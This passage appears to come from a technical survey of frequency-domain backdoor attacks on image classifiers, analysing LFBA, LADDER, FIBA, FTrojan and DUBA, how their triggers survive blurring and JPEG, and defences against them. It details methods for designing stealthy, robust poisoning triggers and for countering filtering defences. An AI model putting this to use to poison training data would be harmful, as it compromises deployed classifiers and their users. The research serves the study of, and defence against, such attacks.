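On a scale that preserves squared distance, the coefficients outside the circle therefore had an average power of about 59 before filtering. Saving the image with whole-number pixel values puts back a rounding error of about 1/12 per coefficient. The power outside the circle falls from about 59 to 0.08, a factor of roughly 700. (Clipping would put back a little more.)

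A drop that large, across more than half of the coefficients, should be easy to see in a single image. But harmless images can also lack fine detail if they are out of focus or have been enlarged, which makes the attack harder for a defender to identify. Ordinary blur usually fades out gradually, though, whereas this attack leaves a circle with a sharp edge.

Liu and colleagues tested three defences, all of which analyse the network's outputs or neurons rather than the image's spectrum. Zeng and colleagues' detector might well miss this attack, since none of the five random alterations used to train it removes detail. But a defender could easily add filtered images to the training set, and the detector would then probably find the trigger.

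### LFBA

*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) returns to FTrojan's method of adding fixed amounts to DCT coefficients. Its attack, LFBA, searches for the coefficients and amounts to use. It changes three coefficients, all from the 18.3% of the spectrum nearest the low-frequency corner. The attacker supplies 5% of the training images, with false labels, and has no access to the victim's network.

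This is a broad definition of "low". If the region is a square, each side is $\sqrt{0.183}\approx 43\%$ of the map's, or nearly 14 of the 32 coefficients on CIFAR-10. FTrojan's middle-frequency coefficient, at $(15,15)$, would be just outside the region.

The search minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\delta,\nu}\ \underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}L\big(f_s(T(x)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)}_{\text{effectiveness}}+\underbrace{\lVert D(T(x)-x)\rVert_2}_{\text{stealth}},\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

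Here $\nu$ is the set of three positions, $\delta$ is the amounts added at those positions, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned images, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any coefficient.

The network $f_s$ is a partly trained substitute for the victim's network, which the attacker can't access. For each candidate trigger, the attacker poisons the images, briefly trains the substitute on them and measures its loss. A low loss means that the substitute has quickly learned to connect the trigger with the target label, and the attacker hopes that the victim's network will do the same. The search doesn't need gradients, so the attacker can treat the substitute as a black box too.

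Qiao and colleagues call the second term a penalty for "dual-space stealthiness", meaning stealth in both pixels and frequencies. However, the DCT preserves squared distance, so the term measures only the total size of the change, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The trigger stays at low frequencies only because the search is restricted to them.

The search method is simulated annealing, which normally makes small changes to its current solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. It does this less often as a "temperature" falls. The algorithm printed in the paper is simpler. It draws new positions and amounts at random each time and keeps the best trigger so far, so the temperature only determines how long the search runs. (The printed comparison keeps the trigger with the higher objective, which must be a misprint, since according to the text the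 search minimises it.) Random search is reasonable here because a region of 187 coefficients contains only about a million sets of three.

### LFBA's results

| Attack | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, PSNR | Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet, ASR | Tiny-ImageNet, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.14% | – | – | 54.60% | – | – |
| SIG | 92.14% | 99.98% | 25.3 dB | 51.98% | 99.49% | 25.4 dB |
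| FTrojan | 92.53% | 99.82% | 41.2 dB | 53.41% | 99.38% | 42.3 dB |
| FIBA | 91.13% | 68.83% | 29.7 dB | 51.11% | 92.14% | 29.4 dB |
| LFBA | 92.91% | 99.88% | 44.3 dB | 53.64% | 99.90% | 43.5 dB |

Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. On CelebA faces, also 64 pixels wide, LFBA had an attack success rate of 99.91% and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 46.3 decibels. Clean accuracy was 78.79%, compared with 79.20% without the attack.

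LFBA's ASR is barely higher than FTrojan's or SIG's, which were already close to the maximum. Its main advantage in this table is that it changes the image less. On CIFAR-10, FTrojan's squared pixel change was about twice as large as LFBA's. The PSNR for FTrojan is close to the 40.9 decibels its designers reported, which is some evidence that the measurements are comparable.

A PSNR of 44.3 decibels means a typical pixel change of about 1.6 of the 255 levels. If the trigger is in all three colour channels, the average size of the change to each coefficient is about

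$$\sqrt{\frac{1024\times 2.41}{3}}\approx 29,$$

where 2.41 is the mean squared pixel change. FTrojan adds 30 to each of its coefficients. So the individual changes are about the same size in the two attacks, but LFBA makes them where photographs have more natural variation.

Restricting the search to low frequencies had little effect on ASR. A version that searched the whole spectrum reached 99.73% on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 91.21%. The search is restricted because the low-frequency version survives filtering much better.

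### LADDER

LADDER comes from an overlapping group of authors at Delft. (Liu and colleagues here are Dazhuang Liu's group, not Xinrui Liu's, which designed the low-pass attack.) Liu and colleagues presented it at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2025. The threat model and the part of the spectrum are the same as in LFBA, and LADDER also changes three coefficients. The main difference is that LADDER treats its objectives separately:

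- effectiveness, measured by the loss on a substitute network
- stealth, measured by the difference between the clean and poisoned images' spectra
- robustness to image processing, which favours lower frequencies

LFBA adds its loss and stealth terms without weights, so the balance between them depends on arbitrary choices of scale. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would multiply the stealth term by 255 and leave the loss unchanged. Averaging the loss over the 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images instead of summing it would divide it by 2,500. Either change could lead the search to a different trigger.

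LADDER avoids this by keeping a population of triggers and comparing them one objective at a time. One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose trigger A has a loss of 0.1 and a size of 0.6, B has 0.3 and 0.2, and C has 0.4 and 0.7, and all three are equally robust. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, because A has a lower loss and B is smaller. The search favours triggers that no other trigger dominates and uses them to produce new candidates. Changing the scale of an objective doesn't affect these comparisons.

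The result is a range of compromises, some of them useless to an attacker. For example, a trigger of almost zero size may be undominated because no other trigger is as small, even if no network could learn it. LADDER therefore also applies preferences that exclude impractical triggers.

The substitute has the same purpose as in LFBA, but its architecture differs from the victim's. This makes the test of the black-box claim more convincing, since a real data supplier wouldn't know which architecture to copy. Liu and colleagues report an ASR of at least 99% on five datasets, including CIFAR-10. LFBA's ASR is about as high, so stealth and robustness have to justify the more complicated search.

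### Two different results for FIBA

LFBA and LADDER share several authors, and both papers compare their attack with FIBA on CIFAR-10. Qiao and colleagues report an ASR of 68.83% for FIBA, while Liu and colleagues report 97.60%, nearly as high as the ASR of their new attack.

The two groups may have used different mixing ratios or trigger pictures, and either difference could plausibly account for the gap. The ratio alone made a large difference to ASR in *FreqDoor*. The 68.83% is therefore not good evidence that amplitude mixing at low frequencies is ineffective. It is also only weak evidence that LFBA's search is necessary, because better settings for FIBA might have closed most of the gap.

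### Smaller triggers are harder to learn

Qiao and colleagues varied the limit $\epsilon$ and the number of coefficients to see how small the trigger could be. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The default for CIFAR-10 and German signs is three coefficients, each with a limit of 0.5.

On German signs, reducing the limit to 0.01 eventually brought ASR below 20%. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell sharply as the limit dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. Using more coefficients partly made up for a tight limit. With a limit of 0.1 on German signs, ASR was 77% with one coefficient and 92.8% with four. With a limit of 1, a single coefficient gave an ASR of nearly 100%.

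These results suggest that the total size of the trigger matters more than the number of coefficients. With $n$ coefficients and a limit of $\epsilon$ on each, the squared change in each channel is at most $n\epsilon^2$. This maximum is 0.75 for the default setting and 1 for the single large coefficient, and both reach an ASR of almost 100%. At a limit of 0.1, the maximum is only 0.01 for one coefficient and 0.04 for four.

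The default CIFAR-10 trigger may already be close to the smallest that works. Its PSNR implies a squared change of about 0.038 per channel, one-twentieth of what the limit allows. With a limit of 0.1, the largest possible trigger with three coefficients has a squared change of 0.03, which isn't much smaller, yet ASR had already fallen sharply. (This assumes the orthonormal scale. The weights printed in the paper are half as large in each direction, but with those weights the default limit would be even further above the measured change.)

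At the smallest limit, ordinary image files also become a problem. In a 32 by 32 image, changing one coefficient by 0.01 moves no pixel by more than

$$\frac{0.01\times 255}{16}\approx 0.16$$

levels. Three such changes add up to less than half a level, so rounding to whole numbers would erase the trigger completely. An attacker who supplies ordinary image files can't use a trigger that faint, whatever a network might be able to learn from unrounded values.

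A small trigger also needs enough poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, LFBA's ASR was still above 86% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% (250 images), but only about 20% at 0.1%. The attack did better on German traffic signs, with an ASR of around 80% at 0.1%. Qiao and colleagues describe the attack as robust to the poisoning rate, which seems too strong given the CIFAR-10 result.

### How much does low frequency itself cost?

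A trigger's frequency, as well as its size, affects how well a model learns it. Liu and colleagues compared noise of equal size in different parts of the spectrum and found an ASR of 86.12% at low frequencies and about 100% at higher ones. FTrojan also had a much lower ASR at $(4,4)$ than at $(28,28)$.

Yang and colleagues' score would predict a larger penalty. To keep the same score after moving from frequency $k_2$ down to $k_1$, an attacker would have to make the trigger larger and accept a PSNR lower by

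$$10\,\alpha\log_{10}\frac{k_2}{k_1}\ \text{decibels}.$$

For a tenfold drop in frequency, this is 20 decibels with an exponent of 2 and 27 decibels with an exponent of 2.70. LFBA evidently didn't incur nearly that large a penalty, since it had a higher PSNR than FTrojan and a similar ASR. One reason may be that ASR can't rise above 100%. With 2,500 poisoned images, both triggers are easy enough to learn that a large difference in score has little effect on ASR. The search may also have found coefficients that networks learn well. LFBA's region also extends far enough that some of its triggers may not be at very low frequencies.

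The penalty would probably be clearer with fewer poisoned images. Yang and colleagues used their one-pixel checkerboard on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned training images, all correctly labeled, and reached an ASR of 95.72%. LFBA needed far more poisoned images, but the checkerboard trigger could change each pixel by up to 10 levels. A full checkerboard of that strength has a PSNR of 28.1 decibels and about 40 times the squared change of LFBA's default trigger. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the advantage of high frequency from that of a larger pixel change. A fair test would match the PSNR and the number of poisoned images.

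### Later designs

More recent work uses low frequencies mainly to help the trigger survive processing. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) finds that many invisible triggers depend on faint high-frequency detail, so compression weakens them. Yang and colleagues also tested a lower-frequency version of their checkerboard, which survives the suppression of high frequencies better than the original.

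*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) has a different kind of processing to deal with. It attacks diffusion models, a type of image generator, that other people use as a source of training images. These models first compress each image with an encoder that smooths away fine detail, and this weakens ordinary pixel triggers. The attack therefore trains a network to produce triggers that work both before and after blurring:

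$$L_{\text{smooth}}=L_{\text{atk}}(x+\delta,\,y')+\beta\,L_{\text{atk}}(x+G_\sigma*\delta,\,y').$$

Here $L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the trigger produces the attacker's label $y'$, $G_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur used in place of the encoder, and $\beta$ weights the blurred version. The attack then averages the triggers produced for many images of the target class and smooths the average, because a different pattern for each image is hard for a generator to memorise.

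This is close to Zeng and colleagues' approach, which also builds a blur into the trigger's optimisation. But they remove the high frequencies from every update, while this formula only rewards a trigger for working without them. The final smoothing removes much of the remaining fine detail.

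## Do filtering and compression remove frequency triggers?

Blurring or compressing images before classification disables most triggers at middle and high frequencies, but low-frequency triggers usually keep working. In tests on CIFAR-10, a light blur cut FTrojan's ASR from nearly 100% to 6%, while LFBA's stayed above 98%. The same blur also lowered the classifiers' clean accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

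### What a blur does to each coefficient

A 3 by 3 Gaussian filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. A common version uses the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 along each axis. In a picture $N$ pixels wide and high, this multiplies the DCT coefficient at $(u,v)$ by

$$g(u,v)=\cos^2\frac{u\pi}{2N}\,\cos^2\frac{v\pi}{2N}.$$

A 32 by 32 picture therefore keeps 93% of its coefficient at $(4,4)$, 30% at $(15,15)$ and less than 0.001% at $(31,31)$. FTrojan uses the last two positions, so its middle-frequency change shrinks from 30 to about 9 and its high-frequency change disappears. A common 5 by 5 filter has the same effect as applying the 3 by 3 one twice, so it keeps 86% at $(4,4)$ but only 9% at $(15,15)$.

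The filters also weaken some coefficients in LFBA's "low" region. At $(13,13)$, near its outer corner, the smaller filter keeps 42% of the coefficient and the larger one keeps 17%.

Researchers also test two filters that adapt to the picture. A Wiener filter smooths flat areas more than areas with strong detail. BM3D groups similar patches from across the picture and suppresses weak detail in each group.

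### What JPEG does

JPEG separates brightness from colour, and many encoders then halve the resolution of the colour channels. The encoder takes the DCT of each 8 by 8 block and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$D'=q\cdot\text{round}(D/q).$$

JPEG's quantization steps are generally larger at higher frequencies. In the standard tables at quality 50, they run from 10 to 121 for brightness and are 99 for most colour coefficients. At quality 90, they are a fifth as large.

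FTrojan's change of 30 is spread over sixteen of these blocks, or about $30/\sqrt{16}=7.5$ in each. With a step of 20, JPEG rounds any coefficient within 10 of zero to zero, and fine colour detail in photographs is usually close to zero already. Even light compression should therefore erase most of the trigger. FTrojan puts its trigger in fine colour detail because people barely notice it, which is also why JPEG discards that detail.

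Quantization steps are smaller at low frequencies, and the coefficients of natural images vary over many steps. Adding a small amount therefore makes some coefficients round up to the next multiple of the step size and leaves the rounded values of others unchanged, so on average much of the change survives.

### Four versions of LADDER

Liu and colleagues tested frequency most directly, running LADDER's search in four parts of the spectrum with the same attack settings. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10.

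| Processing | Low | Middle | High | Whole spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.95% | 99.49% | 99.99% | 99.94% |
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 | 95.17% | 11.79% | 5.92% | 6.32% |
| Gaussian, 5 by 5 | 94.33% | 3.18% | 2.20% | 2.52% |
| Wiener, 3 by 3 | 94.83% | 9.82% | 6.23% | 8.56% |
| Wiener, 5 by 5 | 92.65% | 3.86% | 2.24% | 4.49% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.86% | 9.72% | 9.15% | 9.57% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 79.79% | 9.10% | 8.40% | 6.45% |
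| Brightness, 1.1 | 91.94% | 9.08% | 10.74% | 8.81% |
| Brightness, 1.5 | 83.32% | 9.83% | 13.37% | 8.77% |

The paper reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 90.23% for the low-frequency version and 17% to 18% for the other three versions. The lower averages are too high because they include the unprocessed images, which the 90.23% average excludes. Over the eight operations alone, the other three versions average 8.30%, 7.28% and 6.94%, roughly the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

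The brightness results are odd, though, because brightening a picture multiplies every frequency by the same factor, apart from clipping, so it shouldn't weaken middle- and high-frequency triggers more than low-frequency ones. FTrojan's trigger is also at middle and high frequencies, and its ASR was still about 75% at both brightness settings. The three failed versions of LADDER may therefore be fragile for some reason besides frequency, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of frequency. Without the brightness rows, the low-frequency version averages 91% and the others 6% to 8%.

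### LFBA, FTrojan and a simple patch

Qiao and colleagues ran a similar test on LFBA, processing the test images just before classification. They compared LFBA with a version that searched the whole spectrum, FTrojan and the BadNets patch. The first column of figures is the LFBA model's clean accuracy, and the rest are ASRs.

| Processing | Clean accuracy, LFBA | LFBA | LFBA, whole spectrum | FTrojan | BadNets |
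|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.91% | 99.88% | 99.73% | 99.82% | 98.78% |
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 | 72.23% | 98.52% | 7.81% | 6.47% | 15.11% |
| Gaussian, 5 by 5 | 53.54% | 97.27% | 3.59% | 3.25% | 6.88% |
| Wiener, 3 by 3 | 71.92% | 98.22% | 6.93% | 10.54% | 96.02% |
| Wiener, 5 by 5 | 52.03% | 95.65% | 3.66% | 5.28% | 90.81% |
| BM3D, weaker | 88.31% | 99.09% | 13.58% | 15.84% | 98.44% |
| BM3D, stronger | 86.70% | 98.04% | 18.69% | 19.33% | 94.07% |
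| JPEG, quality 90 | 82.72% | 89.75% | 9.54% | 9.36% | 97.85% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 76.19% | 75.93% | 8.54% | 8.58% | 92.59% |

JPEG at quality 50 did the most damage to LFBA, but the attack still worked three times in four. FTrojan collapsed under everything. (LADDER's paper has the same FTrojan figures for the six operations that the two tests share, so this is one result and not two.)

Frequency alone doesn't determine whether a trigger survives. The BadNets patch survived JPEG at quality 50 better than LFBA did, even though the patch's edges give it plenty of high-frequency energy. A bright patch has coefficients many times larger than JPEG's quantization steps, and both the Wiener filter and BM3D are designed to preserve strong edges. Only the plain Gaussian blur stopped the patch. Most of a patch's energy is at low frequencies and survives a blur, so the network had probably learned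 to depend on the sharp edges.

### FIBA and the checkerboard

FIBA's low-frequency trigger survives blurring about as well as LADDER's, even though FIBA doesn't search for good coefficients. In Liu and colleagues' test, its ASR was 94% to 95% after each of the four Gaussian and Wiener filters and 82% after JPEG at quality 90. This is evidence that a trigger's position in the spectrum protects it, however the attacker chose that position.

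The paper reports an ASR of 38.67% for FIBA after JPEG compression at quality 50, but this may be a copying error. It reports the same ASR and the same clean accuracy (70.43%) for brightness 1.5, and such different operations are unlikely to match on both figures to two decimal places. The low ASR makes more sense for brightness, because FIBA's trigger includes the image's average brightness.

The supplement to *Don't FREAK Out* also tests a high-pass filter, which removes gradual changes across an image and keeps the fine detail.

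| Processing, CIFAR-10 | FIBA | FTrojan | Check Your Other Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.54% | 100% | 100% |
| Low-pass | 71.42% | 7.14% | 7.14% |
| High-pass | 14.28% | 85.71% | 64.28% |
| JPEG | 92.85% | 0% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 71.43% | 0% | 0% |

Each filter disabled the attacks that use the frequencies it removes. If filtering simply damaged all faint triggers, the two filters would have affected each attack similarly. Neither filter is a practical defence, since clean accuracy fell to between 26% and 37%. The ASRs are also imprecise. Every ASR for processed images is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that the test used very few images, perhaps only 14. With 14 images, a different result on one image would change the ASR by about seven percentage points.

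Yang and colleagues varied the frequency of a single attack. JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 85 kept the attack success rate of their one-pixel checkerboard below 1% on CIFAR-10, however strong they made the trigger at test time. Their coarser checkerboard stayed effective under milder compression and was also more robust to the removal of high frequencies. They conclude that how well these defences work depends on the trigger's frequency, and that the defences do not remove the underlying vulnerability.

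### The cost in clean accuracy

Blurring pictures this small greatly reduces clean accuracy. The 3 by 3 Gaussian filter cut the LFBA model's clean accuracy from about 93% to 72%, and the 5 by 5 filter cut it to about 54%. Qiao and colleagues hadn't retrained the network on filtered images, so it was classifying pictures much blurrier than any it had learned from. LFBA's ASR fell by less than three points.

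Light compression offers a better trade-off against high-frequency triggers. JPEG at quality 90 reduced FTrojan's ASR to 9.36% and lowered clean accuracy only from 92.53% to 89.22%. But the same compression lowered clean accuracy by 10 points for the LFBA model and about one point for the LADDER model, so a defender would have to measure the loss on their own classifier.

### Training on filtered images

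A defender could try to recover some accuracy by also training the network on processed images. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) called this "vaccinating" a network and used it against adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network that has no backdoor. *Shield* (2018) found that retraining on compressed images, together with compressing the inputs, helped a network recover accuracy lost to adversarial examples.

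Filtering or compressing a poisoned training set may leave a weakened backdoor trigger in the images, and the network can learn that trigger instead of the original. Wang and colleagues tested this on FTrojan by filtering the data before training.

| Filter on training data | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | German signs, clean accuracy | German signs, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 87.12% | – | 97.20% | – |
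| Gaussian, 3 by 3 | 69.72% | 26.38% | 90.81% | 8.45% |
| Gaussian, 5 by 5 | 53.21% | 19.48% | 89.20% | 6.40% |
| Wiener, 3 by 3 | 70.24% | 9.16% | 92.87% | 3.54% |
| Wiener, 5 by 5 | 61.04% | 5.84% | 89.79% | 3.08% |
| BM3D, weaker | 82.34% | 15.84% | 92.31% | 4.42% |
| BM3D, stronger | 81.40% | 19.33% | 91.53% | 10.82% |

FTrojan mostly failed in both groups' tests. Its ASR after the 3 by 3 Gaussian filter was 26% here, compared with 6% in Qiao and colleagues' test. The networks differed, but the higher ASR is what one would expect if the retrained network had partly learned the 30% of the middle coefficient that survives the blur.

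The agreement on BM3D is weaker evidence. Qiao and colleagues' two ASRs for FTrojan are identical to these, and their clean accuracies are exactly 5.00 points higher, so those entries may not come from a new experiment.

Wang and colleagues' claim that the results imply a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness seems too strong, because they don't say whether they also filtered the test images. If they didn't, the network learned from blurred pictures and then had to classify sharp ones, which could account for much of the lost accuracy. It would also explain why retraining seems to have recovered so little, with 53% accuracy after the 5 by 5 filter in both groups' tests. Accuracy fell much less on German signs, by 4 to 8 points, perhaps because large, simple shapes are still recognisable when blurred.

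### Attackers who train on processed images

Hammoud and Ghanem proposed two defences against their own attack, JPEG compression and an autoencoder (a network that reduces an image to a compact code and rebuilds it). The autoencoder almost completely disabled the trigger on CIFAR-10, and "20%" JPEG compression (presumably quality 80) brought the ASR close to zero.

They then showed that an attacker could respond by adding compressed or autoencoded versions of the poisoned images to the training set, so that the network also learns what the trigger looks like after processing. With this change, the ASR stayed above 80% even beyond 25% compression, a level that reduced clean accuracy by 10%.

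The extra versions make the backdoor harder to plant with few poisoned images. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with no processing at test time.

| Poisoning rate | ASR, ordinary attack | ASR, with JPEG versions | ASR, with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.54% | 1.76% | 0.66% |
| 0.2% | 72.31% | 18.02% | 3.08% |
| 1% | 99.44% | 96.48% | 90.11% |
| 3% | 99.79% | 99.34% | 98.46% |

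Clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10, but it sometimes fell on German traffic signs. With both kinds of processing and 3% poisoning, WideResNet34 scored 89.46% on clean signs, compared with 97.26% under the ordinary attack. A user who tested the finished model might notice a drop that large.

The counter-move also makes vaccination risky. A defender who retrains on compressed copies of an unchecked training set compresses the poisoned images too, which may train the model to respond to the trigger even after compression. The risk would be greatest for triggers that partly survive compression.

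An attacker who controls the compression can also control where the distortion falls. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* does this with region-of-interest coding, which lets an encoder use more data for some parts of a picture than for others.

### Repairing only the suspicious frequencies

A defender who has the trained network can target specific frequencies instead of blurring the whole image. The supplement to *Don't FREAK Out* describes a method that finds the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive for a given image, sets them to zero, and uses a second network to fill them in.

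Replacing half of the frequencies cut FIBA's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 96.54% to 5.59%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 92.51% to 87.10%. Replacing a quarter cut FTrojan's ASR to 0.85%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. None of the ordinary filters did nearly as well against a low-frequency trigger. But the trade-off between clean accuracy and ASR was much worse on ImageNet, so the method may only suit small images.

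## Can a trigger be hidden in pixels and spectrum at the same time?

Shrinking a trigger can make it less noticeable in both pixels and spectrum, but also makes it harder for a network to learn. Changing the trigger's shape without shrinking it often hides it better in one domain and exposes it in the other. Several attacks combine transforms or add limits to avoid this tradeoff. The evidence that they succeed is mixed, partly because some of the measurements can't detect the changes the attacks make.

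### Why the two aims conflict

Three different changes to a 32 by 32 greyscale image can each give a PSNR of 40 decibels. For each one, the squared pixel changes add up to about 6,660, and so do the squared changes to the orthonormal DCT coefficients.

| Change | Size in pixels | Size in coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient | At most 5.1 levels | 82 |
| One pixel | 82 levels | At most 5.1 |
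| Random noise everywhere | Typically 2.6 levels | Typically 2.6 |

The first change appears as a faint ripple in the picture but a spike in the spectrum, while the second appears as a visible dot in the picture and causes no spike.

Random noise has no spike in either domain, so the conflict isn't absolute. But noise stands out at high frequencies, where photographs have little power. A smooth trigger fits the natural spectrum better, but its slow changes can appear as blotches in plain areas such as sky. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* says that Zeng and colleagues' smooth trigger is hidden in the spectrum but visible in the pixels, and that FTrojan and FIBA have the opposite problem.

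### How DUBA builds its trigger

The paper's own attack, DUBA, combines three transforms. The attacker can alter part of the training data but doesn't know the network's design or control its training.

DUBA first applies a wavelet transform to the clean picture three times, splitting the smooth part again each time. It then mixes detail from a fixed trigger picture (a dog's ear) into the second and third levels:

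$$H'=(1-a)H_{\text{clean}}+a\,H_{\text{trigger}}.$$

(The printed formula has the weights the other way round. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's example pictures are clean when the weight is zero.)

The paper calls this high-frequency information, but DUBA does not change the finest level of detail. In an image 32 pixels wide, the second and third levels cover roughly DCT indices 4 to 16, and Qiao and colleagues call much of that range low-frequency in LFBA.

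The next step uses the Fourier transform. DUBA keeps the phase of the mixed picture but restores the clean picture's amplitude:

$$F'(u,v)=A_{\text{clean}}(u,v)\,e^{i\varphi_{\text{mixed}}(u,v)}.$$

At this point a Fourier amplitude map can't reveal the trigger, because the amplitudes are the same as the clean image's. The change remains in the phase, and it left faint lines in the pixels.

DUBA then mixes the result with the clean picture in the cosine domain to weaken those lines. Finally, it removes the trigger from pixels that are nearly black or white, where people would notice it most. Training images get heavier masking and a weaker trigger ($a=0.4$) than test images ($a=0.6$).

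### The cosine step is an ordinary blend

The DCT is linear, so mixing two pictures' coefficients and converting back is the same as mixing the pixels. The paper acknowledges this and applies the DCT twice to achieve what it calls deeper fusion. But applying a linear transform twice is still linear. Let $p$ be the picture after the Fourier step, $x$ the clean picture and $\lambda$ the mixing weight. The first inverse transform gives

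$$\lambda D(p)+(1-\lambda)D(x),$$

and mixing this with $D(x)$ again before the second inverse transform gives

$$\lambda\big[\lambda p+(1-\lambda)x\big]+(1-\lambda)x=\lambda^2p+(1-\lambda^2)x.$$

The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.7, so the whole step multiplies the trigger by $\lambda^2$, or 0.49. This raises PSNR by 6.2 decibels and leaves the shape of the trigger's spectrum unchanged. A pixel blend with a weight of 0.49 would do the same.

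Tests of Zeng and colleagues' detector fit this reading. The 2023 preprint of *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* reports that the detector caught about 65% of images made with only the wavelet and Fourier steps and 49.96% of images from the full attack. A trigger half as strong could explain that drop without any special property of the cosine transform.

The paper also tested smaller values of $\lambda$. At 0.2, a twelfth of the default strength, ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 52.36%. The paper's PSNR implies a typical pixel change of about 3.2 levels at the default, which would shrink to about 0.26 levels at 0.2. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers when saving the image would erase most of that change. The experiment probably used unrounded values, or the code may apply $\lambda$ differently from the formula.

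### DUBA's results and stealth tests

| Dataset, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, DUBA | ASR | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.91% | 91.55% | 99.98% | 38.0 |
| German signs | 99.32% | 99.21% | 99.92% | 36.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 92.12% | 91.55% | 99.24% | 36.2 |
| FER2013 facial expressions | 63.22% | 62.65% | 99.89% | 36.1 |

Besides PSNR, the paper uses two other measures of similarity in pixels. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures, and lower is better. SSIM (structural similarity) compares their brightness, contrast and structure, and identical pictures score 1:

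$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two pictures, $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, and the small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. If the change $\delta$ has a mean of zero and no correlation with the picture, this simplifies to about

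$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma_\delta^2/(2\sigma_x^2)}.$$

SSIM therefore penalises a change less in a picture with strong contrast, but this expression has no term for the change's frequency. Like PSNR, SSIM can't show whether a trigger stands out in the spectrum.

Small differences in SSIM are also a weak basis for ranking attacks. BadNets' SSIM on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.989 in the preprint to 0.970 in the published version, which put DUBA ahead of BadNets even though DUBA's score stayed at 0.977.

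The paper's evidence that the trigger is hidden in the spectrum is mainly pictures of the difference between clean and triggered images. DUBA's Fourier map is almost black, which is unsurprising because one step of the attack restores the clean amplitudes. The paper also reports results for Hadamard, wavelet and Laplace transforms, where the trigger became visible only after roughly tenfold amplification. It concludes that DUBA will probably escape future detectors that use other transforms. But how dark a map looks depends on its brightness scale, and a detector can amplify its input as much as necessary.

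The only numerical test uses Zeng and colleagues' detector. Its detection rate was 91.72% for BadNets, 96.41% for Blend, 68.95% for WaNet, 58.2% for FIBA and 49.96% for DUBA. The paper counts a rate below 50% as successful evasion. But if the rate is the share of triggered images caught, the detector still caught about half of DUBA's. That result would be no better than guessing only if the detector also flagged about half of the clean images.

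### DUBA measured by another group

Liu and colleagues, who designed LADDER, later ran DUBA as a baseline and got much lower PSNR and SSIM values.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, DUBA's paper | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | German signs, DUBA's paper | German signs, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 37.98 dB | 29.35 dB | 36.01 dB | 31.82 dB |
| SSIM | 0.977 | 0.942 | 0.972 | 0.938 |
| LPIPS | 0.0081 | 0.0027 | 0.0201 | 0.0034 |

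The PSNR gap on CIFAR-10 means the squared pixel change was about seven times as large in Liu and colleagues' version of DUBA. This doesn't look like a misprint, because they separately report a total trigger size that implies a PSNR of about 29.0 decibels. The two papers also agree closely on FIBA, at 29.46 and 29.69 decibels. DUBA is therefore far less visible than FIBA by its designers' measurements, but about equally visible by Liu and colleagues'.

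Part of the gap may arise because DUBA uses a weaker trigger in training than in testing, and Liu and colleagues measured 1,000 test images. Raising the trigger weight from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the wavelet change 1.5 times as large, which lowers the result by about 3.5 decibels. If the original measurements used the training triggers, this would explain less than half of the 8.6-decibel gap. Leaving out the cosine step would lower the result by another 6.2 decibels, but there is no evidence that Liu and colleagues left it out. The comparison on German signs is less direct, since the original images were 64 pixels wide and those used by Liu and colleagues were 32.

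LPIPS moved in the opposite direction. By that measure, Liu and colleagues' version is less visible, so a paper that reported only LPIPS would have presented it as stealthier.

DUBA worked as an attack in both groups' tests. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues got an ASR of 99.99% and a clean accuracy of 91.97%, compared with 93.14% without the attack. They still list DUBA as stealthy in both domains, a rating that only LADDER shares in their comparison.

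But DUBA's trigger was fragile. A 3 by 3 Gaussian blur cut its ASR to 6.31%, and JPEG compression at quality 90 cut it to 11.18%. The effect of the blur is surprising because the trigger skips the finest level of detail, and the blur keeps at least half the amplitude of any horizontal or vertical wave with a DCT index of 16 or less. The network may have learned to rely on finer detail that DUBA adds unintentionally, for example at the sharp edges of the mask.

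### Wavelet triggers in remote sensing

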